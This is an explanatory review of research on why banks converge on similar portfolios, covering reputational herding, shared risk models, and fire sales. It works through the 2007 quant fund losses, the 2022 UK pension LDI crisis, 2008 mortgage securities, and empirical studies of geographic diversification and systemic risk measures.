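A manager who is wrong along with a colleague looks as good as one who is right alone. Able managers see the same clue, so agreement is a sign of ability, and disagreement suggests that at least one manager is guessing. If the first manager invests on a favourable clue and the second receives an unfavourable one, the second considers success and failure equally likely. Investing gives the second manager an average reputation of 57%, compared with 33% for declining, so the second manager invests and nobody else learns about the unfavourable clue. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) describes the motive as sharing the blame.

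Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding required able managers to make similar mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on their paper, showed that this is unnecessary except in a special case, which in the example is when success and failure start out exactly equally likely. If everyone starts out slightly optimistic, two conflicting clues cancel out and the optimism remains. Investing is then more likely to prove right, so the second manager invests even if able managers' clues are independent. This does harm when a failure would cost so much more than a success would earn that the investment is a bad bet despite the favourable odds.

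The result makes the reputational explanation more plausible because the explanation needs fewer assumptions. It still assumes that managers care mainly about how others judge them, but a manager with a large personal stake in the bank would have a reason to act on the unfavourable clue.

### Shared rules and risk models

Banks can also converge by following the same good advice. According to *Systemic Risk* (2019), a review of research on financial networks, the prevailing view before the 2007 crisis was that diversification would make each bank safer and therefore make the system safer. Banks that acted on this view could end up with the same mix of assets even if they didn't hope for a rescue and their managers didn't fear for their reputations.

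Regulators can strengthen institutions' tendency to become alike by rewarding diversification. Wagner (2006), in *The Broadening of Activities in the Financial System*, argues that when institutions expand into each other's business, each looks less risky although the total risk in the system stays the same. If a regulator then lets them hold less capital, it rewards them for becoming alike. Wagner therefore doubts that diversified institutions should get such relief. He also sees a benefit in similarity, because similar institutions have less need for arrangements to share risk, which may work badly.

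Supervisors can also reward similarity in how they choose which banks to close. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a study of American commercial banks from 1992 to 1997, which found strong evidence that closures depended on how a bank compared with the industry average. Under such a rule, a bank that has a bad year is less likely to be closed if the other banks had the same bad year.

Shared methods of measuring risk also make banks alike. Two banks that apply the same formula to the same price history will consider the same assets safe, buy them, and reach their risk limits at about the same time. Capponi and Weber (2019), in *Systemic Portfolio Diversification*, point to evidence that banks sell risky assets in downturns to bring their value at risk back into line with their capital. A limit on debt has the same effect. By their calculation, a bank with debts of 20 times its capital and a limit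 of 33 times has to start selling once its assets lose 1.9% of their value. Any other bank with the same debts, limit and assets has to start at the same moment. This explains how shared models can make banks act alike, but not how much of the similarity among real banks comes from them.

### Whether banks would choose to differ

A careful bank might foresee that if it holds what everyone else holds, it will have to sell when they sell, at low prices, so it has a reason to hold something else. Capponi and Weber modelled banks that reason this way.

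Each bank knows what the others hold and chooses its own portfolio before prices change. If a fall in prices pushes its debt above the limit, it sells just enough to get back to the limit, selling each asset in proportion to its holdings. Sales lower prices, more so for assets that are harder to sell. All assets have the same expected return, so each bank chooses the portfolio that minimizes the expected cost of forced sales.

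Even with foresight, banks choose identical portfolios if they are all equally close to their debt limits or if all assets are equally easy to sell. Other sellers make forced sales more expensive, but they don't change which mixture of assets is cheapest for a bank to hold. In Wagner's 2011 paper, by contrast, identical investors choose different portfolios. Capponi and Weber explain that each of his investors is too small to incur a penalty by selling alone, whereas a large bank lowers prices even when it is the only seller.

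The banks choose different portfolios if they have different amounts of debt and some assets are easier to sell than others. The bank closer to its limit expects to sell more often, so it prefers the asset that is easy to sell. The other bank then has a reason to hold less of that asset, which gives the first bank a reason to hold even more. This makes it more likely that at least one bank has to sell, but less likely that both do.

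But they do not move far enough apart. Valley considers the losses that Coast's sales would cause it, but not the losses that its own sales would cause Coast. Total costs would be lower if both moved further apart, and a tax on each bank equal to the expected losses it causes the others would correct this. The movement can also be small. In one numerical example, sales lower the price of one asset six times as much as the other's, yet both banks keep roughly three quarters of their money in the asset that is easier to sell.

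Expected costs are also higher when the two banks have equal debts than when their debts differ somewhat. In this model, a rule that led every bank to have the same ratio of debt to capital would remove their reason to choose different assets.

These results come from a simple model with no bank failures and only one round of selling. In the published version, Capponi and Weber (2024) report numerical evidence that the conclusions also hold with more banks and assets. The assumption that banks sell some of every asset they hold may matter more. *Price mediated contagion through capital ratio requirements with VWAP liquidation prices* (2019) compares such banks with banks that choose what to sell to minimise their own losses. In its two-bank simulations, the usual trade-off between diversification and diversity disappears when banks minimise their losses.

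### Causes that do not depend on banking

Acharya and Yorulmazer's explanation depends on banks expecting a rescue. Other organisations may also hope for public help, but that hope would lead them to become alike only if help came mainly when many failed at once and was worth more than what a sole survivor could gain.

Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi used a model of depositors to show that the externality can arise without a rescue or a market price. The same conflict can arise wherever an organisation chooses its own protection and other people suffer most when several organisations fail together.

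Concern for reputation can also make organisations alike outside banking, wherever managers are judged partly by comparison with their colleagues. After a breach, a hospital's head of security can more easily defend having bought the product that most hospitals use than an unusual one. Shared advice, common standards and similar ways of measuring risk can have the same effect in any field, although the forced selling that follows in banking needs a market.

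In these models, the main reasons for banks to differ from one another depend on a market. A bank may choose to differ because it hopes to buy a failed rival cheaply, or because it wants to avoid selling when everyone else is selling. An organisation with neither motive has less reason than a bank to differ from its peers.

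## How similar positions turned into joint losses in 2007 and 2022

In the Valley and Coast calculations, the harvest alone determines how much the loans lose. When institutions hold assets they can sell, fire sales can add to the loss. This seems to have happened to American investment funds in August 2007, and it happened to British pension funds in September 2022. Most of those involved had used widely accepted methods.

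### The arithmetic of a fire sale

Suppose Valley and Coast own the same kind of bond and nothing else. Each has bonds worth 100, debts of 90 and capital of 10, so its assets are ten times its capital. This ratio is its leverage, and the banks' lenders will not let it go above ten. Suppose also that if the banks sell 9% of their bonds, the price drops by 0.5%, and that smaller sales have a proportionately smaller effect. Then some bad news lowers the price by 1%:

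1. Each bank loses 1. It now has assets of 99 and capital of 9, so its leverage is 11.
2. Capital of 9 supports assets of only 90, so each bank sells bonds worth 9 and uses the money to repay debt.
3. The sales lower the price by another 0.5%.
4. Each bank loses 0.45 on the bonds it kept, which puts it over the limit again, so it sells more.

| Round | Fall in price | Loss for each bank | Bonds each bank sells | Capital left |
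|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.45 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.21 | 1.92 | 8.34 |
| All rounds | about 2% | 1.87 | 16.8 | 8.13 |

The banks' own selling causes about half of the total fall in price. If Coast had no debt and could keep its bonds, the price would fall by only about 1.3%. If Coast held different assets, it would lose nothing from Valley's sales.

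*When Micro Prudence Increases Macro Risk* (Corsi, Marmi and Lillo, 2016) gives the general rule that a bank's forced sale equals its leverage minus one, multiplied by its assets and by the percentage loss on them. A bank with a leverage of 10 has to sell $9 of assets for every $1 it loses, while a bank with a leverage of 2 has to sell only $1. Something similar may happen outside finance when many organisations patch their software in the same emergency.

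The loop can also connect unrelated assets. Suppose each bank has 50 in bonds and 50 in shares, whose prices have always moved independently. Bonds fall by 2%, so each bank loses 1 and has to sell 9. If the banks sell some of both, share prices fall by about 0.5% although nothing has happened to the companies. An analyst who had studied prices in calm years, when neither bank was near its limit, would have found no correlation. The link comes from who owns the assets and how much those owners have borrowed, and it may not show up in prices until one of them has to sell.

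### How cheap diversification can make prices unstable

In Corsi and colleagues' model, diversification affects both borrowing and similarity. Banks choose at random from a set of assets, and each additional asset costs something to acquire and manage. A bank's value at risk must not be greater than its capital. A well-spread portfolio varies less, so the same rule lets the bank borrow more. The permitted leverage is

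λ = 1 / (α √(σ_s² + σ_d²/m)),

where m is the number of assets the bank holds, σ_d measures the risk peculiar to each asset, σ_s measures the risk common to all of them, and α expresses how strict the rule is. If an innovation makes diversification cheaper, m rises and so does λ. One example is securitisation, which turns bundles of loans into securities that banks can trade.

The table applies the formula to one of the paper's sets of values, with 20 assets to choose from. The last column compares each fall in price with the one before it.

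| Assets each bank holds | Permitted leverage | Average overlap between two banks | Next fall in price, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 5% | 0.46 |
| 4 | 35 | 20% | 0.85 |
| 7 | 42 | 35% | 1.03 |
| 20 | 54 | 100% | 1.33 |

When the last figure is below 1, the price falls shrink and the market settles, but above 1 each fall is larger than the one before. In this example, the falls start to grow once banks hold about seven assets, even though two banks then have only about a third of their portfolios in common. The model can also produce bubbles, because rising prices add to the banks' capital and let them borrow more to buy more.

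Cheaper diversification at first makes each bank's portfolio steadier. Past a certain point, the banks' own trading makes the portfolio more volatile again. Risk estimates based on past prices lag behind this change, so they are too low while leverage is rising.

In this formula, the tipping point depends on leverage and on how easily the market absorbs sales. Overlap doesn't separately affect the tipping point, but it determines how many banks suffer from the same falling prices. Diversification therefore adds to the danger only through the extra borrowing it permits. The model assumes that banks always sell to get back to their target leverage and never raise new capital. The British pension funds had to sell even though they had plenty of capital elsewhere.

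### August 2007: funds with the same strategy

Quantitative equity funds use computer models to choose shares. Many were market-neutral, meaning they bought shares they expected to do well and bet an equal amount against shares they expected to do badly, so a general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect on them. But in the week of 6 August 2007, about a year before the height of the 2008 financial crisis, several of the most successful funds suffered record losses.

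*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) collects some of the losses reported in the press. Highbridge's Statistical Opportunities Fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August, Tykhe Capital's largest fund had lost about 20%, and Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30% in a week. Goldman's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures typical variation, and under a normal distribution a move of 25 standard deviations would practically never happen.

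The funds keep their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it buys the shares that did worst the day before and bets against those that did best. They assumed that the purchases and bets together were worth eight times the fund's capital.

| Date | Simulated strategy | S&P 500 index |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −4.6% | +0.6% |
| 8 August | −11.3% | +1.4% |
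| 9 August | −11.4% | −3.0% |
| 10 August | +23.7% | 0.0% |

Khandani and Lo think a large fund or a bank's trading desk sold a market-neutral portfolio in a hurry, possibly to cover losses on mortgage-related investments, which were harder to sell than shares. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds then cut their own positions, which made the losses on 9 August 2007 worse. A fund that kept its positions through Friday would have ended the week only slightly down, but many had already sold and missed much of the rebound.

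The funds shared a common strategy. Each was well diversified, with several hundred positions on a typical day, but the funds differed little from one another. No regulator had recommended the strategy. Managers studied the same price history and found the same patterns, many of which academics had already described in journals. Many also used the same commercial risk software, from suppliers such as MSCI/BARRA and Northfield, which made their portfolios even more alike. Rothman, who analysed the losses at the time, said that the risk models had not allowed for quantitative managers "becoming our own asset class, creating our own contagion".

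Borrowing had grown as the strategy became popular. The simulated strategy's average daily return, without borrowing, fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007. To match its 1998 return, a fund would have had to raise its leverage from 2 to almost 9. The simulated strategy was barely affected in August 1998, when Russia's default caused huge losses at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. This fits the idea that by 2007, the funds using it were more numerous, larger and more indebted.

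The account remains a hypothesis, because Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' own records. The rebound on 10 August is good evidence for it, since prices would probably have stayed down if the strategy had stopped working. In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2008) examined about 805 million trades from that summer. They concluded that the selling had started in July, and that from 8 August some of the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell had withdrawn. The market could then absorb less selling than the funds had expected.

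### September 2022: pension funds with the same hedge

A defined benefit pension scheme promises its members an income based on their salary and length of service. The scheme values these promises by working out how much it would have to invest today to pay them later. A payment of £100 in ten years' time requires about £68 today if investments earn 4% a year, and about £82 if they earn 2%. The scheme's liabilities therefore rise when interest rates fall.

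The scheme can protect itself by holding gilts (British government bonds), because their prices also rise when interest rates fall. This is called liability-driven investment, or LDI. A scheme that cannot afford all the gilts it needs can use an LDI fund that borrows. The Work and Pensions Committee's *Defined benefit pensions with Liability Driven Investments* (2023) gives the example of a scheme with liabilities of £100 and assets of £90. The scheme puts £50 into a fund that borrows another £50 and buys gilts worth £100. That leaves £40 for investments with higher returns.

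If gilt prices then fall by 20% and the liabilities fall in step, the hedge works as planned:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme's liabilities | £100 | £80 |
| Gilts in the LDI fund | £100 | £80 |
| Fund's debt | £50 | £50 |
| Scheme's stake in the fund | £50 | £30 |
| Scheme's other investments | £40 | £40 |
| Shortfall | £10 | £10 |
| Fund's leverage | 2 | 2.7 |

The scheme is no worse off, but the fund's leverage has gone up and its lenders want more security. To get back to a leverage of 2, the fund must either get £10 from the scheme or sell £20 of gilts. If many funds sell, gilt prices fall further.

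The Bank of England raised interest rates on 22 September 2022, and the next day the government announced large unfunded tax cuts in its mini-budget. The yield on 30-year gilts, which rises as their price falls, went up by 0.3 percentage points that day, another 0.5 points on Monday 26 September, and 0.67 points between Tuesday morning and Tuesday evening. The Bank heard that several LDI funds would probably have to start winding up on Wednesday, which would have led their lenders to sell the gilts they held as security. According to the BBC's *Risk of £50bn bond sale sparked emergency Bank of England move*, the Bank feared forced sales of £50 billion.

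The Bank announced late on Wednesday morning that it would buy gilts. It pledged to buy up to £65 billion and had bought £19.3 billion when the programme ended on 14 October. By January it had sold the gilts at a profit of £3.8 billion.

Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *Fire Sales of Safe Assets*, estimated how much of the fall in gilt prices came from the funds' own selling. LDI funds held about £300 billion in assets and sold gilts with a face value of about £25 billion. The mini-budget would have lowered gilt prices anyway, so the study compared gilts of nearly the same maturity that LDI funds held in large and small amounts. At the worst point, forced selling had lowered the price of the heavily held gilts by about 7% relative to the others. The gap closed by the end of October, which suggests that the sellers had no special information about the gilts they sold. Pinter and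 colleagues attribute at least half of the fall in long-dated gilts to LDI selling.

The shared practice in this case was hedging. The schemes had moved their money into one market instead of spreading it over the same wide mixture of assets. By 2022 bonds made up about 72% of their investments, up from 28% in 2006. Defined benefit schemes owned about 90% of all index-linked gilts, which pay more when inflation rises. The episode is therefore evidence about common exposure and forced selling, but only indirect evidence about uniform diversification.

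Several bodies had encouraged the hedge. Accounting standards from the early 2000s made companies report pension deficits on their balance sheets, which gave them a reason to want stable figures. The Pensions Regulator encouraged schemes to match their assets to their liabilities, though it left the decisions to each scheme's trustees. Investment consultants advised the trustees. The head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, told the Work and Pensions Committee that some consultants had given "templated advice" to a range of clients. By the end of 2021, about 60% of private-sector schemes used LDI. A partner at the pensions consultancy LCP acknowledged in *Strong case for further improvements to the regulation of pension scheme investment* (2023) that schemes' decisions may have been sensible in isolation but affected the whole financial system.

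### Why schemes with enough money still had to sell

Most schemes had other investments that could have supported their LDI funds. Pinter and colleagues calculate that the funds' debt was never more than 15–20% of the funds' and schemes' combined balance sheet. But lenders had a claim only on each fund's assets, and schemes had to send money within days. Trustees often had to approve the transfer first, and selling other investments to raise the cash typically took more than a week. Some trustees did not know that their fund accepted transactions only once a week.

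The problem was worst in pooled funds, where several schemes, often small, invest together. Each scheme could wait for the others to pay, and none had to add to what it had already invested. In the weeks after the mini-budget, pooled funds sold about 13 percentage points more of their gilts than funds with a single owner. Outside investors were also slow to buy. Hedge funds had made money from the fall in gilt prices and could have bought, but trading records suggest that some waited for prices to reach the bottom.

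Explanations differ on which part of this arrangement was most to blame. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, in *Leveraged LDI strategies worsened September 2022 financial turmoil says Lords Committee* (2023), blamed borrowing, and its chairman said that without it there would probably have been only some volatility and a market correction. Pinter and colleagues put more weight on the separation between funds and schemes. In a shorter account, *What caused the LDI crisis?* (2024), they note that British life insurers came under less stress despite being economically similar to pension schemes. *Fire Sales of Safe Assets* adds that insurers kept their debts on their own balance sheets, so all their assets were available to back those debts. The comparison is good evidence that separation mattered, but it does not rule out borrowing as a cause, because an LDI fund with no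 debt would have had no lenders to satisfy.

### What changed after 2022

The main change was a larger safety margin. In 2018 the Bank had checked whether the biggest pension schemes could cope with a one-percentage-point rise in yields. Yields rose by more than that in September 2022, and the most acute trouble was in pooled funds used by smaller schemes, which the check had not covered. In March 2023 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds should be able to withstand a rise of at least 2.5 points, with an additional margin for everyday movements. A 2.5-point rise would cut the price of a 20-year gilt by roughly 40%. Schemes should also be able to send money to their funds within five days, and those that cannot should keep a larger margin.

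By then the funds had become safer. In November 2022 the regulators in Ireland and Luxembourg, where most pooled funds are based, said the funds could withstand a rise in yields of 3 to 4 percentage points. The Pensions Regulator and the FCA issued new guidance in April 2023. The Pensions Regulator also expected schemes to need less borrowing over time, because their finances had improved. That month, 87% of schemes had more assets than liabilities. The rest may take longer to close their deficits, because money held in reserve cannot earn higher returns elsewhere.

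These measures make forced sales less likely without making pension schemes less similar. One witness told the Work and Pensions Committee that requiring more security might create a new form of herd behaviour. The committee also thought that planned rules on how schemes should fund their pensions would push even more of them into the same investments. In June 2023 it asked the government and the Pensions Regulator to halt these rules until they had assessed the effect on financial stability. In its response, which the committee published that November as *DB pensions with Liability Driven Investments (LDIs)* (2023), the government accepted several of the committee's other recommendations and promised to analyse the episode further.

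## What 2008 and the bank data show

The funds that lost money in August 2007 were well diversified and very similar to one another. The banks that needed rescuing a year later fit that description less well. American house prices had fallen, many borrowers had stopped paying their mortgages, and securities backed by those mortgages had lost much of their value. Lenders stopped trusting banks that might hold these securities. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, and governments rescued several other large institutions. Some people attribute the crisis to banks' efforts to diversify, and others to concentrated bets on housing, heavy borrowing and nervous lenders.

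### The argument that banks had converged

Haldane and May describe three ways in which banks became alike before the crisis. Banks relied more on wholesale funding (large, mostly short-term loans from other financial firms and professional investors). They bought structured credit (securities made by pooling many loans and dividing up the payments). And they managed the resulting risks with the same value-at-risk models. The first two changes could look like diversification to an individual bank, because they gave it a source of money besides its depositors and a small part of thousands of loans from all over the country.

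Structured credit's dependence on diversification helps to explain why it failed so badly. The issuer divides a pool of mortgages into tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the highest loses money only after all the tranches below it have been wiped out. Suppose a pool contains 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default in a given year, and the top tranche loses money only if more than 12 default. If borrowers default for unrelated reasons, the chance of that is about 0.15%. Now suppose house prices fall everywhere in one year out of ten, and 23% of borrowers default in those years, compared with 3% in other years. The average default rate is still 5%, but the top tranche now loses money in about 10% of years.

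A bank that replaced its local mortgages with top tranches therefore exchanged a risk specific to it for one it shared with every other holder. This exchange is the strongest link between the theory of uniform diversification and the crisis.

Haldane and May offer little direct evidence that banks' portfolios had converged. They observe that assets had become more concentrated among the world's five largest banks than among the top five hedge funds, which were in much less trouble. They call this evidence tentative, and it is weak, because a few large banks can dominate an industry without holding the same assets. Beale and colleagues, whose model supports diversity, say they do not treat common asset exposure as central to the crisis.

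### Who held the mortgage securities

Before the crisis, many people believed that banks had used securitisation to get rid of credit risk. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in 2004 that new instruments had allowed the largest banks to pass much of it to institutions with far less debt. Erel, Nadauld and Stulz (2012), in *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much*, checked how much had stayed with the banks by estimating how much American bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks) held in tranches rated A or better.

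| | Highly rated tranches as a share of assets |
|---|---|
| Median bank | less than 0.2% |
| Average bank, 2006 | about 1.3% |
| Average bank with a large trading portfolio, 2006 | about 5% |
| The same banks, including off-balance-sheet holdings | 6.6% |
| Citigroup, including off-balance-sheet holdings, end of 2006 | 10.7% |

The median bank held less than 0.2% of its assets in these securities, but Citigroup held about $201 billion of them. Citigroup wrote down $18 billion in the last quarter of 2007, and $17 billion of that came directly or indirectly from highly rated tranches. Some large banks' holdings exceeded their tier 1 capital, the capital that regulators consider most reliable. Shareholders in the fifth of banks with the largest holdings did about 14% worse during the crisis than other bank shareholders.

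These figures suggest concentration at a few large banks more than a mixture that every bank held. The banks that made the securities were the ones that kept them. Erel and colleagues suggest several reasons: a bank that makes securities holds some while it looks for buyers, its staff feel confident judging them, and buyers may be reassured that the maker also holds some.

The same study casts doubt on some more general explanations. Romano (2019) argues that internationally harmonised regulation leads banks into the same strategies, so that when a strategy fails the damage spreads around the world. Capital rules did favour highly rated tranches, since a bank could need more than fifty times as much capital to hold a dollar of the lowest tranche as a dollar of a highly rated one. But all American banks faced this incentive, and most bought very few of the securities. The largest banks also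 differed widely in how much they held, which is hard to explain if they were all counting on a rescue. Erel and colleagues also did not find that the heaviest holders gave their top executives worse incentives or had less independent risk managers.

One of their findings does support Haldane and May. Before the crisis, banks with large holdings looked no riskier than the rest by common measures such as borrowing and estimated distance from default, even after allowing for other differences between banks, so everyone who relied on those measures would have missed the same danger.

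The figures leave out investment banks such as Lehman, which did not have to report their holdings consistently. They also cover only one kind of exposure to housing. Banks also lost money on ordinary mortgages they had kept, and those holdings may have been more alike from bank to bank. So the data count against the idea that most banks had converged on structured credit, but do not rule out a wider common exposure to property.

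### Borrowing and nervous lenders

The damage from a given loss also depended on how banks had funded their assets, because a smaller loss could ruin a bank with less capital. Haldane and May note that capital had been shrinking relative to total assets for at least 150 years in Britain and the United States. Banks' stocks of cash and easily sold assets had also been shrinking for at least half a century.

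Haldane and May write that many observers think the most important feature of the crisis was that banks stopped lending to each other. A bank that fears running short of cash calls in its loans to other banks, or renews them for shorter periods. Those banks then do the same to their own borrowers. Unlike losses on loans between banks, this pressure can spread without weakening, and it can reach a bank that owns no mortgage securities.

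The two accounts of the crisis disagree mainly about assets. The main mechanism in the second account is a run by short-term lenders, but as Haldane and May point out, the run did so much harm partly because so many banks depended on the same kind of lender. A plausible combination of the two accounts is that concentrated housing exposure produced the first large losses, thin capital made them dangerous, and shared dependence on wholesale funding spread the trouble. Diversification contributed by making the top tranches look safe enough to hold in bulk. The stronger claim, that ordinary banks failed together because they had all bought the same diversified mix, does not fit the figures on who held the securities.

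### What happened when American states let in outside banks

A single crisis has too many causes for anyone to isolate the effect of diversification, but a gradual change in American law provides a better test. For much of the twentieth century, states barred banks from other states. In 1978 Maine offered to admit banks from any state that would admit Maine's in return, but no state took up the offer until New York passed a similar law in 1982. Over the next 12 years the other states opened at different times, some to banks from every state and others only to banks from chosen states. By 1994, 76% of the pairs of contiguous states had removed the barriers between them, and the Riegle–Neal Act, a federal law passed that year, removed the rest.

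Goetz, Laeven and Levine (2014), in *Does the Geographic Expansion of Bank Assets Reduce Risk?*, used these changes to study 788 bank holding companies between 1986 and 2007. Comparing banks that had expanded with banks that had not could mislead, because banks choose whether to expand. A bank that plans to make riskier loans might move into new places to offset the risk, which would make expansion look less protective than it is. In their data, diversified banks had steadier share prices than undiversified ones, but within the same bank over time, the relationship vanished or reversed.

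They needed a reason for expansion that had nothing to do with a bank's appetite for risk, and combined the legal changes with geography to get one:

1. They estimated how the share of its assets that a bank keeps in another metropolitan area depends on the distance and on the two areas' populations, using only places the bank could legally enter. Banks tend to expand nearby, so a Los Angeles bank is more likely to enter Flagstaff, Arizona, than Portland, Oregon.
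2. They used the estimates to predict each bank's share in every area in every quarter, and put zero wherever the law still kept the bank out.
3. They turned the predicted shares into a diversification score, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares. A bank with everything in one area scores 0, and a bank split evenly between two areas scores 0.5.
4. They measured how a bank's risk changed with the part of its actual diversification that these predictions could explain.

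When Arizona opens its border, the predicted score of a Los Angeles bank rises regardless of its managers' attitude to risk. The method still assumes that the legal changes affected risk only through expansion. That assumption could be wrong, because an agreement that lets a bank into another state may also let competitors into its own. Goetz and colleagues controlled for how concentrated each local banking market was, and found no systematic differences in risk between pairs of markets before they opened to each other.

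Risk here is the volatility of a bank's weekly share returns. An increase of one standard deviation (0.205) in the diversification score lowered it by an estimated 34% on a logarithmic scale, or about 28% in ordinary terms. A bank based entirely in one area would get this increase by moving about 12% of its assets to a second area. This fits the two-bank calculations, in which a bank gets most of the protection from the first small step away from specialisation.

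The effect was more than four times as large when a bank expanded into an area with a different mix of industries. Goetz and colleagues give the example of a San Francisco bank that moves half its business elsewhere. Las Vegas would offer it more protection than Flagstaff, because services provide over half of the jobs in Las Vegas but only a little over a third in Flagstaff, whose economy resembles San Francisco's. The direction of this result is more believable than its size, because the estimates, taken literally, imply that moving half the business to Las Vegas would remove about 97% of the volatility of the bank's shares.

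Loan quality did not improve after banks expanded, so the gain seems to have come from spreading risk and not from more careful lending. But the sample ends in 2007, just before the crisis, so it mostly shows how diversified banks coped with moderate shocks, while the theory predicts trouble in severe ones.

Not every bank used its new freedom. Only about 295 of the 788 companies ever had assets in more than one metropolitan area. *Diversification of Geographic Risk in Retail Bank Networks* (Aguirregabiria, Clark and Wang) similarly concludes that the 1994 Act gave banks in small states more scope to spread their risks, but that few banks did so.

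### The effect on the rest of the system

A bank's own volatility does not reveal what its troubles would mean for other banks. Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, proposed a measure that is meant to do so. CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole financial system, given the condition of one particular bank. ΔCoVaR (delta CoVaR) is the difference between two such figures:

A bank's ΔCoVaR is the system's value at risk when the bank is in distress minus the system's value at risk when the bank is in its median state.

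Suppose the financial system has a 1% chance of losing more than 7% of its value in a typical week for a bank, and a 1% chance of losing more than 10% when that bank is in distress. The bank's ΔCoVaR is the difference, 3 percentage points.

Chu, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Bank Geographic Diversification and Systemic Risk*, applied the same combination of legal changes and distance to this measure. They found that geographic diversification raised a bank's ΔCoVaR by making banks' assets more similar. The effect was stronger for banks in states whose economies moved less closely with the national economy.

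That last result makes sense if a bank in an unusual state starts out different from most other banks and becomes more like them when it expands. Goetz and colleagues found that a bank's own risk falls most when it moves into an area unlike its home. Together, the two studies suggest that the kind of expansion that protects a bank best may also do the most to make it resemble other banks.

A simple calculation shows how a bank can become safer while its ΔCoVaR rises. If returns follow a normal distribution, a bank's ΔCoVaR at the 1% level is 2.33 × ρ × σ, where σ is the volatility of the financial system and ρ is the correlation between the bank and the system. The formula does not include the bank's own volatility. The table uses invented correlations and assumes that the system's weekly volatility is 3% and that expansion lowers the bank's volatility by 28% but raises its correlation with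 the system.

| | Before expansion | After expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's weekly volatility | 5% | 3.6% |
| Bank's own value at risk | 11.7% | 8.4% |
| Correlation with the system | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| ΔCoVaR | 2.8 points | 4.2 points |

The calculation also exposes a weakness of ΔCoVaR. The measure defines distress as a loss equal to the bank's own value at risk, which was 11.7% before the expansion and only 8.4% afterwards. It therefore doesn't count the bank's milder bad weeks as an improvement.

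Measures that start from one bank's distress can also exaggerate the increase in joint failure. In the two-bank calculation with an ε of 10%, replacing specialised banks with identical ones only doubles the chance that both fail, but the chance that Coast fails if Valley has failed rises tenfold, from 10% to 100%. Chu and colleagues provide good evidence that diversification tied banks more closely together, in line with the theory. But a higher ΔCoVaR alone is not enough to establish that joint failures became more frequent, or that the country would have been better off with undiversified banks.

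ΔCoVaR also does not establish causation. A bank and the financial system may fall together because of contagion or a common exposure. Both matter to a regulator worried about joint failure, but they call for different remedies.

Adrian and Brunnermeier calculate that a forecast of ΔCoVaR made at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of its actual level in the 2007–09 crisis, so the measure does give some advance warning. The bank characteristics that helped predict it included high borrowing, large size and a mismatch between short-term debts and long-term assets. This supports the view that borrowing and fragile funding played a large part in 2008, though similarity between banks may also have mattered.

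Geographic diversification may even make runs less likely. *Bank geographic diversification and funding stability* finds that banks that collect deposits in more places have steadier deposits, especially those that customers can withdraw on demand. These banks also pay less for funding and lend more to small businesses. Steadier deposits would have been valuable in 2008. A study of how similar banks' assets are could easily miss this benefit, because it comes from collecting deposits in more places, which need not make a bank's loans resemble those of other banks.

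### Do more unusual banks pose less risk?

León, Liu and Renneboog (2023), in *Banking Stability*, measured differences between banks directly. They compared 74 American bank holding companies on 365 items from their accounts, such as types of asset, sources of income and off-balance-sheet contracts, for every quarter from mid-2000 to the end of 2021. They put the items on a common scale and calculated the distance between two banks as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Each bank's score is its average distance from the others, with large banks counting for more.

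They then compared the scores with SRISK, an estimate of how much capital a bank would lack after a severe fall in share prices. Their version assumes that world share prices fall by 40% over six months and that a bank needs capital equal to 8% of its assets. Suppose a bank owes 90, and its shares are worth 10 but would lose half their value in such a fall. The shares would then be worth 5, and the bank would have 95 in assets on this measure. It would need capital of 7.6, so its SRISK is 2.6. If its shares would lose only a fifth of their value, it would have slightly more capital than it needs.

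Banks that differed more from the others had lower SRISK. In the preferred analysis, which reduces the influence of extreme values, an increase of one standard deviation in a bank's score was associated with a fall in SRISK of about 4.8%, or $59 million for the average bank. Without that adjustment, the fall was about 19%, or $236 million, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The adjusted result was also no longer statistically significant when León and colleagues weighted all the other banks equally instead of by size.

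The result is a correlation, with no equivalent of the legal changes that help identify cause and effect in the studies of expansion. SRISK depends partly on a bank's size and borrowing, which also affect many of the items in its accounts. León and colleagues controlled for some of these characteristics in further tests, and the relationship remained, but other differences between the banks could still explain part of it.

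León and colleagues call the evidence on recessions inconclusive. In the unadjusted version, more unusual banks had higher SRISK in recessions, the opposite of the general pattern. They suggest that investors may expect governments to be less willing to rescue a bank that is unlike its peers, which would fit the theory that banks copy each other in the hope of being rescued together. But the reversal disappears in the adjusted version.

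León and colleagues also found that the average difference between banks fell before Lehman's bankruptcy, rose to a peak in 2011 and then declined over the following decade. They see the fall as a possible warning sign, because the differences were also small before the 2020 recession. The pattern is suggestive at best. León and colleagues think fire sales and falling values of commonly held assets could explain the fall just before Lehman's collapse, so it may have been an effect of the crisis. Goldman Sachs, a very unusual bank, entered the database only in 2008, which may account for some of the later rise. And the 2020 recession began because of a pandemic, not because banks were similar.

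That recession also shows why a measure based on share prices needs careful reading. León and colleagues' figures imply that the banks' combined SRISK was about $500 billion at the end of 2008 and about $480 billion at the end of 2020, but no comparable wave of bank failures followed the 2020 reading. SRISK estimates what would happen if share prices fell by another 40%, and in 2020 governments and central banks had acted on a huge scale to support the economy. Share prices respond quickly to new information about banks, including information missing from their accounts. They also reflect investors' moods and hopes of a rescue, and they can stay high while an unnoticed danger builds up.

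At the end of 2008, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo also accounted for 84% of the estimated shortfall. Four banks of this size would have dominated the result even if many small banks had been quite different from one another.

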